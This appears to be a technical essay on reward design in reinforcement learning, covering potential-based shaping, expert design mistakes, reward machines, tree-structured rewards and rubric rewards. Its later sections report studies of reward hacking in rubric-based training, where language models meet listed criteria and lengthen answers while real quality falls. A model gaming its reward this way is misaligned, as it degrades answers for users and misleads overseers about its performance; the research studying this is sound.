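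The same reward could also score very differently at different values of γ. One that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise, scored about 13,000 with γ at 0.99 and about 94,000 with γ at 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 expert-written rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. The rankings of the rewards were practically unrelated for four of the six pairs of algorithms, and the highest correlation (tau) was 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Most of the correlations are uncertain because there were so few rewards, but the gap between those two scores persisted when they repeated the test 30 times.

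The top-ranked rewards offer some support for the outcome-only view. For two of the neural-network algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. For Q-learning with γ at 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was the task reward on a different scale. It gave 0.5 when the agent was not hungry and −0.05 when it was hungry, regardless of thirst.

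With γ at 0.5, though, the best reward did take thirst into account. This fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's argument that a short-sighted learner may need a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

### What the experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid. The researchers call the participants experts, although they ranged from advanced undergraduates who had studied reinforcement learning to PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters. The participants knew how the researchers would score the agent, and the ten best entries earned a $10 bonus.

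All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward, so nobody needed shaping, but 97% of the participants added some. They tried about four rewards each, on average.

More than half (53%) of the submitted rewards failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues tested each reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's score with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. One reward that passed only with neighbouring corners gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, so when food was far away, the best policy under it was to stay hungry.

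The study also found that 68% of participants (15 of 22) had overfitted their rewards. This excludes people who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even the easy test. The definition of overfitting was also fairly lenient. A participant counted as overfitting if, with any one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had rejected led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than their final choice. Over 5,000 episodes, that averages only 4 steps out of 200 per episode.

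Some of the differences were much larger. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. But the 53% is more worrying, because an agent that learned those rewards perfectly would still do the wrong thing, whichever learning algorithm it used.

Most of the invalid rewards seem to have come from participants rating how good it was to be in each state and using the ratings as rewards. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% of them used such ratings at some point. One reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35).

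This is a sensible ranking of single moments, but the algorithm adds the rewards up, so an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking can collect up to 0.3 per step indefinitely.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so the agent stays at the food for about ten steps and earns at most about 10. It then loses 9 walking back to the water hungry and thirsty. Its net reward for those 19 steps is at most about 1, and the outward walk earns no more per step than staying by the water. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever.

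Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay by the water, but the same person wrote the reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

The outcome reward avoids this mistake because its total is easy to interpret as the number of steps without hunger. Once the designer assigns different values to intermediate states, checking the reward requires comparing long sequences of events, which these experts rarely did even when the reward had only four numbers. More complicated rewards are probably harder to check, though Booth and colleagues studied only one grid. They also told participants exactly what counted as success, which a designer in practice may have to work out.

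### When nobody can learn from the outcome

Critics of the outcome-only view reply that a reward is useless if no agent can learn from it. An agent that presses at random would need, on average, about two quadrillion presses to open a hypothetical lock with fifty positions. The reward would be legible, but there would be no trained agent to use or oversee. Devidze's agents in LINEK also failed to learn from the task reward.

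Practice in robotics supports the critics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning on robots have relied on direct shaping, with no guarantee that it preserves the best policy. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto add a bonus to the reward in one of their algorithms, to encourage exploration.

The experiments by Booth and colleagues do not refute this objection, because shaping was unnecessary in their task. They are good evidence that people add shaping when they don't need it and often get it wrong, but little evidence about whether designers could manage without it on a task where the outcome reward fails.

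Defenders of outcome rewards can fairly say that they never proposed blind search. They want designers to put their knowledge into initial policies and value estimates, which works as well as shaping on the lock. But designers then need a good starting policy or a reasonable guess at the values, and for a robot with many joints, a reward for staying upright may be much easier to write.

People also cannot always predict an agent's behaviour from a reward that states only the outcome. Randløv considers it a great advantage that the designer has to say only which states are good and which are bad, because the agent can then find solutions that nobody knew. For example, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself, handled one opening differently from human experts. Later analysis showed that its way was better, but nobody could have predicted it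 from a reward for winning. If the agent's methods matter as well as its results, a reward for the result alone may leave out something the designer cares about.

Knox and Booth both suggest writing two reward functions as a compromise. The designer first writes a task reward with no shaping and uses it to judge the agent. Any shaping goes into a separate function, which the designer can adjust to suit the learner. Knox recommends plotting both returns during training, so that the designer notices if the shaped return is improving but the task return isn't. On the lock with the bonus of 0.1, the looping agent would have a shaped return of about 9 and a task return of 0. The designer would see the problem, but only after the agent had learned to loop.

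## The view that guidance can be added without changing the goal

A designer who writes the task reward and the shaping as separate functions still has to make sure that their sum favours the same behaviour as the task reward alone. People who hold the third view point to a proof that one kind of shaping always passes this test. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that designers can add as much guidance as they like without changing the optimal policies, if it takes the form

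F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters and γ is the discount factor. The potential, Φ, gives each state a number, usually a guess at how promising it is. Broadly, the agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward by moving to one with a lower potential.

### Why the shaping cancels

Suppose an episode lasts three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the three shaping rewards are

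γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of N steps, the same cancellation leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as N grows, if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases, shaping changes the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

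Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping rule that isn't potential-based will make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment. If two routes of equal length connect the same two states, potential-based shaping has to give the same total on both, because the total depends only on the two ends and the number of steps. If a different rule gives 0.2 more on the left-hand route, while the task reward gives 0.1 more on the right-hand one, an agent that learns from the sum will go left.

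A particular environment may never offer such a choice. With γ at 0.9, neither a flat bonus of 0.1 for each correct press nor the penalty of 0.75 for pressing at the first position changes the lock's optimal policy, though neither is potential-based. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against concluding that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The converse means only that no other form is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

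### The lock with a potential

The designer sets the potential to 0.1 times the number of positions the agent has already passed, so it is 0 at the first position, 0.1 at the second and 0.9 at the tenth. The open lock has a potential of 0. The table shows the reward for some presses when γ is 0.99.

| Press | Task reward | Shaping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first position | 0 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
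| Right, ninth position | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Right, tenth position | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, first position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, fifth position | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, tenth position | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

As with the flat bonus, a single press is enough to tell right from wrong at any position. But after nine correct presses have earned about 0.82 of shaping reward after discounting, the tenth press takes away the same 0.82, whichever button the agent chooses. If the agent opens the lock, it also earns the task reward, so its return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, the same as without shaping. If it presses the wrong button and starts again, the round is worth 0. Looping therefore earns nothing over any number of rounds, whereas under the flat bonus its return was almost five times that of opening the lock.

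### Where an episode ends

The cancellation depends on the potential being zero at the end, and designers can easily get this wrong. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, a good one with a task reward of 100 and a bad one with no task reward. The designer has given the good state a potential of 10 and the bad state a potential of 1,000. The agent earns 1,000γ for entering the bad state and 100 + 10γ for entering the good one, so it prefers the bad state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

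Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings can have equally misleading potentials, and the difference between them then stays in the total reward. The potential has to be zero in whatever state an episode ends in, even if a time limit cut the episode off. The state can have its usual potential in later episodes that only pass through it.

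It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at a time limit, because the mistake may do no harm at first. Suppose a designer makes this mistake on the lock, where each episode stops after 100 presses. An agent could time its presses to be at the tenth position when the limit arrives. With a potential of 0.1 per position, this earns 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.33, which is still less than the 0.91 for opening the lock. If the designer later raises the potential to 10 per position, the same timing earns about 33, so the best agent leaves the lock shut.

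### Shaping as a starting guess

This view is closer to the outcome-only view than it looks. Sutton and Barto would put the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates instead of the reward. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora proved that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping for a learner that keeps a table of values. If one agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives potential-based shaping, and another starts with its estimates equal to Φ and receives only the task reward, then after the same experience their estimates in any state differ by exactly Φ(s), and they make the same choices.

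So the agent that started with good value estimates for the lock would have behaved identically if it had started with zero estimates and used those values as its potential. Bahrpeyma points out that this equivalence requires a rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between their values. The equivalence also doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. A designer can't simply fill in a table of starting values for a network, which is one practical reason to use shaping instead.

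The equivalence also helps explain why a good potential sometimes fails to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential, so that every best action earned 0 and every mistake earned less. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at 0 converged quickly. When estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to keep trying them all. When they start at −1, even a mistake can turn out better than estimated, so the agent may settle on the first wrong action it tries.

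Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the endings. This shifts all shaping rewards by the same amount, except those for steps into an ending, and can make up for unsuitable starting values. Changing the scale of the potential is not a substitute, because the potential should stay below the reward for reaching the goal. With 0.2 per position on the lock, the tenth position has a potential of 1.8, so opening the lock earns an immediate reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Opening it is still the best choice, since a wrong press there earns −1.8, but the agent's first success lowers its estimate for the correct button.

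An agent can also lose reward for a small improvement. With γ at 0.99, moving from a state with a potential of 0.9 to one whose potential is less than about 0.009 higher reduces its reward, because discounting outweighs the improvement.

### Potentials that change and advice in any form

Designers often want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that they can do so without changing the goal, provided the shaping uses the new state's potential at the time of arrival and the old state's potential at the time of departure. The agent's next departure then uses the same number as its last arrival, so the two cancel as before.

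Bahrpeyma describes how software can break this pairing. Many learning systems store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the arrival half of a stored reward but not the departure half, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both halves with the latest potential, the shaping has the right form at that moment, but the agent is learning from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will settle. If the potential depends on the learner's own state, such as its current value estimates, the result holds for a larger process that includes the learner, which isn't the same as preserving the best policies for the original task.

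In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method that turns any advice, expressed as rewards, into a potential, because people find it easier to reward good moves than to rate every state. The agent learns a second value function, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once this function has settled, the difference between its successive values reproduces the original advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that starting the function at zero would guarantee policy invariance.

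Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this method can change which policy is optimal. Its potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping shifts the values of different actions by different amounts. To choose correctly, the agent must add the potential back before comparing actions. The original proof added back the initial potential, which was zero, when it should have added back the current one.

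They confirmed the flaw on a four-cell grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method never converged to the shortest route, even with much more exploration, while agents using the corrected method did. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The amount it added back was more negative than the potentials that had shaped the earlier rewards, so it discouraged the moves that the adviser recommended.

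Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward. Their agent learns values from the task reward alone, learns the advice separately, and combines the two only when it picks an action, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily to zero. With good advice, this method sped up learning on a larger grid and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and the agent recovered from bad advice on the small grid. But they chose how fast the weight fell based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, and a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice.

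### Shaping beyond potentials

Agents often earn bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. Like advice, these bonuses are hard to express as a potential, because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Earlier methods kept them from changing the goal by taking them back, either at the end of the episode or after a fixed delay. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods and the fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent rarely earns any reward without help. None of the methods beat an agent that kept its exploration bonus with no guarantee that the goal would stay the same.

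Forbes and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps two running estimates, one of future task reward and one of future bonuses. It adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would make a worse action look best, or make one of the best actions look worse than another. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping forbids. This method beat the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

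It doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, because it uses information about how much task reward each action leads to in the particular environment. But the exact guarantee assumes that this information is correct, and in practice the agent has only its own estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof also assumes that training settles on stable policies. People can no longer check the guarantee by looking at a formula, and have to trust the neural networks that make the estimates.

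### Potentials from vision-language models

Until recently, somebody had to write the potential by hand. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used a vision-language model instead. They gave the model pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm, with a short description of the task, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a network on the answers to score images and used the score as the potential. They capped the potential at 0.9, below the task reward of 1, and set it to zero in terminal states.

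They compared this with three other rewards on seven tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. The first was the sparse task reward alone. The second was a dense reward written by people who could use the exact positions of objects. The third added the same kind of image score directly to the task reward, without the potential-based form.

The potential-based version learned faster than the task reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on two. On the button task, it also beat the handwritten dense reward. Adding the score directly worked about as well on two tasks, but on three others the agents learned poor policies, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to mistakes in the model's answers. With only five runs per method, the exact differences in speed are uncertain.

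The answers were 48% to 75% accurate across the tasks, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. With one of the two models, at least 80% of the answers on the four tasks favoured the second image.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Answers that were 60% accurate were enough to speed up learning. When every answer was wrong, agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first, but they still learned the task and later overtook the unshaped agents, perhaps because any strong push makes an agent explore more. Some of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore have depended little on the model's accuracy.

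This experiment is good evidence that the potential-based form limits the damage from bad guidance. It doesn't fully meet the conditions of the theorem, because the potential changed during training and the software recalculated all the stored rewards each time. On Bahrpeyma's analysis, an agent in this case learns from one correctly shaped reward after another.

### Language models as guides and as learners

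Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, similarly propose using a language model to supply the potential. The model splits a task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. They argue that people can then audit what the agent will learn in the long run without trusting the model's scores. In a three-state world, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward.

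But their formula has a gap when the subgoal changes. It scores both ends of a step against the old subgoal, even if that step completes it. The next step scores the same state against the new subgoal, so the two terms don't cancel. Suppose the subgoals on the lock are to pass each position in turn, and completing one has a potential of 0.1. Every correct press then earns 0.099 and a wrong press carries no penalty, which is almost exactly the flat bonus. If the model issues a new plan each time the agent returns to the start, the agent can again gain reward by looping. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would fix this. The training experiment could not have exposed the problem, because Hounwanou and colleagues had turned the shaping off to save computing time.

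Language models can also write whole reward functions as code. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) point out that such rewards usually lack the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve which course of action is best. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone may change it.

When the language model is itself the learner, shaping that meets the theorem's conditions can have no effect on training. A common way to train such a model is to score whole answers and compare several answers to the same prompt. Without discounting, and with zero potential at the end, the shaping for a whole answer adds up to −Φ(prompt). This sum is the same for every answer being compared, so it cancels.

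*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by letting the final potential differ from zero. Its potential is a learned score for the quality of the model's reasoning, which is zero for the prompt, so the total shaping equals the finished answer's score. The paper presents this as leaving the optimal policy unchanged. But the final term now depends on what the model wrote, which is the situation Grześ warned about. Of two equally correct answers, the one with the higher score gets more reward, and a reviewer would have to understand the scoring model to know which one that is.

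Shaping can still help if training assigns credit to individual tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests a shaping potential based on a model that predicts length at every token. It recommends training the predictor first and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

### What a reviewer has to check

If the shaping is potential-based, a reviewer who wants to know what the agent is supposed to achieve can read the task reward and skip the potential function, whether it is a table or a huge neural network. In the lock example, the reviewer reads "1 for opening, 0 otherwise" and then checks the few lines of code that calculate the shaping. Those lines should use the same γ as the training, take both potentials from the same version of the same function, and set the potential to zero wherever an episode can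 stop.

This is a serious answer to the view that rewards that teach quickly are harder to read. Explicable reward design measures readability by counting the states where the reward is non-zero, and by that count the potential-based reward that taught fastest in ROOM looks the least readable. But a reviewer who relies on the theorem needs to read only the task reward, which is non-zero in a single state.

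The shortcut works only when developers add shaping to a task reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from methods that replace the task reward, for example with a reward model trained on human judgements. With those methods, the reviewer has no original reward to inspect instead, so policy invariance has no clear meaning.

Policy invariance also preserves any mistakes in the task reward. If the robot arm's task reward depends on the height of the red block's bottom face, turning the block upside down is still a good policy after shaping. When two policies earn the same task reward, the potential can influence which one the agent learns. If two routes to a goal are equally short but one passes close to people, a reviewer who reads only the task reward cannot tell which route the agent will take. Leaving something important out of the task reward is therefore a bigger problem when nobody reads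 the potential.

### Agents that stop short of the optimum

Developers rarely train an agent until it is optimal, so they may learn little about the agent they end up with from a guarantee about optimal policies. In the grid experiment, for example, some of the agents had not converged after 100,000 steps, even with a perfect potential. Hounwanou and colleagues accept that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

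The proof covers the whole ranking of policies, so if a small network can't represent the best policy, the best one it can represent is the same with or without shaping. For a given starting state, the agent's shaped return differs from its task return only by a constant. An agent that loops on the lock has a shaped return of 0, so its developers can see that it is failing, which the flat bonus would have hidden.

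This answers the worry that shaping will hide a failure, but it doesn't make a half-trained agent predictable. An agent that looks only h steps ahead adds up the shaping over those steps, which leaves a term γʰΦ(s_h) that depends on where it ends up, so it heads for states with high potential within its reach. Shaping helps a short-sighted agent this way, but the agent may also follow a bad potential indefinitely. A reviewer therefore has to look at the potential to predict what the agent will do.

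### Potentials that are nearly solutions

Another objection is that a designer must have almost solved the task to write a very helpful potential. Ng and colleagues observed that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the optimal value of each state, but as in ROOM, a designer who has those values has already solved the task.

Rougher potentials can help too. The designer of the lock's potential needs to know that the positions come in order, but not which button is right at each one. The image comparisons on the button task were only 59% accurate, but the agent still learned faster with them than with the handwritten dense reward. These robot tasks suit the method, though, because a picture shows roughly how far the robot has got. In Montezuma's Revenge, the earlier ways of making exploration bonuses safe removed the bonuses' advantage.

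Guidance that looks sensible may not help. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Connect Four with a reward for the result, and gave some of them an extra reward for individual moves based on handwritten rules. They do not describe this extra reward as potential-based. The agents that learned only from results won 57.2% of their games, compared with 46.7% for those with the extra reward. When Luan and colleagues reversed the sign of the extra reward, the win rate fell to 2.8%, so the agents were responding to it. There were only three training runs of each kind, but the comparison suggests that an extra reward can strongly influence learning without improving the results.

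The theorem makes a bad guess much less dangerous, which is valuable when guesses are easy to produce, as they are with a small vision-language model. But the designer still has to find a good guess, which is the hardest part of the job.

### When only the sum survives

The reviewer's shortcut works only if developers record the task reward and the shaping separately. The agent needs only their sum, and that may be all the developers store. In the lock example, a reader would then see only the last column of the table. Opening the lock earns 0.1 in that column, hardly more than any other correct press, and the most noticeable number is the 0.9 penalty for a mistake at the tenth position. The sum favours the same policies as the task reward, but it doesn't show that the goal is to open the lock.

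A reader who sees only the sum of the task reward and the shaping cannot work out the original task reward. Subtracting the shaping for any potential gives another possible task reward, and all of these candidates rank the policies in the same way. Tools that remove shaping before a person reads a reward can pick a simple candidate, but they cannot establish which one the designer wrote.

The obvious remedy is to keep the two parts separate from the start, as Knox and Booth recommend for other reasons. This takes almost no extra work when people write both parts by hand. The record also has to include γ and the conditions that end an episode, since nobody can check the form of the shaping without them. Separating the parts is harder for a reward model trained on human judgements, because it produces a single number and its developers never had two parts to record.

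Even a complete record may not match what happened in training. In some of the Connect Four experiments, the agents looked up their extra rewards in a table prepared in advance. Luan and colleagues found that for one type of agent, only 34% of the look-ups during training returned an entry. In another case, a written summary described training weights that could be positive or negative, but all 1,400 logged values were positive. If entries in a table of potentials went missing in the same way, the terms would no longer cancel, even if the documented formula was correct. A reviewer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore also needs logs of the rewards the agent actually received.

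## The view that a dense reward can be readable if it has structure

People who hold the fourth view would rather write readable guidance than rely on potential-based shaping to let a reviewer ignore unreadable guidance. They argue that a reward's density and its readability are different properties.

The lock's potential changes the reward for almost every press, but it can be described in one sentence. It is 0.1 for each position the agent has passed, and 0 once the lock is open. A neural network that passes or fails a finished essay gives only one signal, with no explanation. Explicable reward design counts the states with a non-zero reward, and by that measure the neural network would be more readable than the lock's potential.

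| | Written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for opening the lock, 0 otherwise | A network that passes or fails a finished essay |
| Dense | The lock's potential of 0.1 per position | A network that scores every camera image of a robot arm |

A written rule can be unreadable if it runs to hundreds of lines, and designers can constrain a learned model to a form that people can follow. Designers usually keep a reward readable by dividing it into parts that a person can check one at a time.

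### Reward machines

In many tasks, whether an action should earn reward depends on what the agent has already done. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents such rewards as diagrams. Each circle is a stage of the task, and each arrow between circles is labeled with an event and a reward.

In their main example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. It starts in a "no coffee" stage. Reaching a coffee machine moves it to a "has coffee" stage and earns nothing. Reaching the office from there earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration at either stage ends the episode with a reward of 0. The robot observes its current stage as well as its location, so it can learn that reaching the office earns 1 only when it has coffee.

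This reward is sparse, but the diagram helps the agent learn from it. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. The learning algorithm can look up what the same step would have earned at the "has coffee" stage, and learn from that imagined step too. When the robot finds coffee, it has already learned the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a learner with a table of values still converges on an optimal policy if it learns this way.

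They also tested the method on a simulated running robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With the imagined steps, the robot completed about nine laps per episode. The same algorithm without them was no better than random after 30 million steps. This strongly supports the fourth view, because the structure that makes the reward readable also speeds up learning without making the reward any denser.

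The method helps less when experience at one stage teaches the agent little about the others. It was unreliable on a second task, where the robot had to reach a single distant point. The method that worked best there treats each arrow in the diagram as a small task and gives a bonus for completing it. Those bonuses are easy to read, but they can change the goal. In the office, an agent trained this way goes to the nearest coffee machine even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. On the lap task, the robot ran past each turning point at full speed before it could slow down and turn.

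A reader of the diagram also has to trust the code that detects the events. If that code records that the robot has picked up coffee whenever it passes a coffee machine, the diagram still looks right, but the robot can earn a reward of 1 for arriving without coffee.

### Trees learned from preferences

A reward machine needs a designer who can name the stages, but sometimes people can say only which of two attempts they prefer. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) turn such comparisons into a decision tree. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the agent's situation, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 units away. Each series of answers leads to a leaf with one reward.

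The algorithm first gives every episode a score that fits people's comparisons. It then spreads each score evenly over the episode's steps and sets each leaf's reward to the average score of the steps that fall there. It keeps adding the test that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, and finally removes tests that contribute little.

Suppose two ten-step episodes score 10 and 0, so each step counts as 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If a test sends eight steps from the first episode and two from the second to one leaf, the reward is 0.8 at that leaf and 0.2 at the other.

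A leaf can therefore have a high reward because of something that good episodes happened to share. Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people, including some for a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful episodes it drove straight ahead. The resulting tree gave the highest reward for being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. Agents trained on it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes didn't try to.

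These faults are visible in the tree, but Bewley and Lecue used it to explain a failure they had already seen. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. A program compared attempts at balancing a pole on a cart and ranked higher those that kept the pole up and the cart on its track. The learned tree had only three tests, which depended mostly on the pole's angle. None captured the limits of the track, because in the training examples the pole usually fell long before the cart reached them.

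Agents trained on this tree scored roughly 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge of the track, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could find it there only by training and testing agents.

Agents can perform somewhat worse when their reward is a learned tree rather than a neural network. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees of about 20 leaves with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. Both learned from comparisons generated from a known reward. The researchers measured how much performance agents lost relative to agents trained on the known reward, on a scale where acting at random loses 100%. The typical loss with trees was 12%, 4% and 5%. With networks it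 was 0% and 1% on two tasks, and on the other the agents did 3% better than with the known reward.

In return, a reader can trace a number in the tree back to the comparisons that produced it. One tree gave a very low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues found 49 comparisons between flights that had dropped below that altitude and flights that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the low flight lost all 49.

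Kalra and Brown report a more direct conflict between learning and readability on two Atari games. Their trees can produce a reward by following the most likely path to a single leaf, which is readable, or by taking a weighted average over all the leaves, which gives a smoother reward but no short explanation for it. They conclude that the averaged reward works best on complex tasks, possibly because the single-leaf reward is too sparse.

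The results only weakly support this. The averaged reward did better in three of four comparisons if we exclude the most extreme runs, but in only two if we average all the runs. Scores varied enormously between runs.

Trees also become harder to read as they grow. Kalra and Brown could interpret a tree with 4 leaves that scored images of handwritten digits, but found a deeper one with 16 leaves hard to follow. The trees for flying had about as many leaves, yet Bewley and colleagues consider them small enough to interpret. They may be easier to read because each test compares one named quantity, such as altitude, with a threshold.

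### Rubrics

For a question about someone's symptoms, there may be no single correct answer to check against. A rubric instead lists what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion j a weight w_j, and let c_j be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

"Rubrics as Rewards" uses weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and an answer meets all of them except the important one, which requires it to state when to see a doctor urgently, the reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. A reader can see that the reward is below 1 because the answer left out that advice.

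*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents explicit criteria as a way to make training signals more interpretable. Designers can also build similar structure into a learned reward model. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a model that bases its reward on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

Rubrics can also express more of what a designer wants than a check of the final answer can. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

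Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with another model as the judge. They compared the weighted sum with a single overall score that the judge gives after reading the whole rubric. The overall score gave the best results, even though nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights more interpretable but brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to practitioners.

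A reviewer can understand any one of these rubrics but will probably read only a sample, because there are so many. A language model wrote a separate rubric, with 7 to 20 criteria, for each of about 20,000 medical questions. That makes between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria for medicine alone. A single generic rubric would be easy to read in full, but it did worse because it left out what particular questions required.

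### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

A criterion may be clear even when it is unclear how the judge applies it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, become part of the reward. Someone reading the rubric would not see that preference.

Better judges solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but they preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two sets without it. The trained model had learned to meet the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric left out, such as being concise.

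Adding up criteria makes this easy, since an answer that mentions more things has more chances to score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose answers became four times as long during training. Their coverage score rose by 5 points, but their appropriateness, which the training reward did not measure, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all, although both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing.

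A careful reader could have noticed that the rubric didn't cover length, but would have found it much harder to predict how much the omission would matter, because each criterion was reasonable by itself.

Some proposed remedies affect readability. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, which leaves reviewers with a fixed text to read. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. A reviewer can still read the full list, but no single step used all of it. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, so a reviewer would need the rubric's earlier versions as well as the final one.

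### Credit for each check

The tests that verify software often consist of many separate checks, so they can supply partial credit without a judge. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, such as searching hundreds of past changes for the one that introduced a fault and then repairing it. The 15,000 training tasks each came with a verifier that the model could not see. If P is the number of checks that pass, the reward is

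r = P / 20

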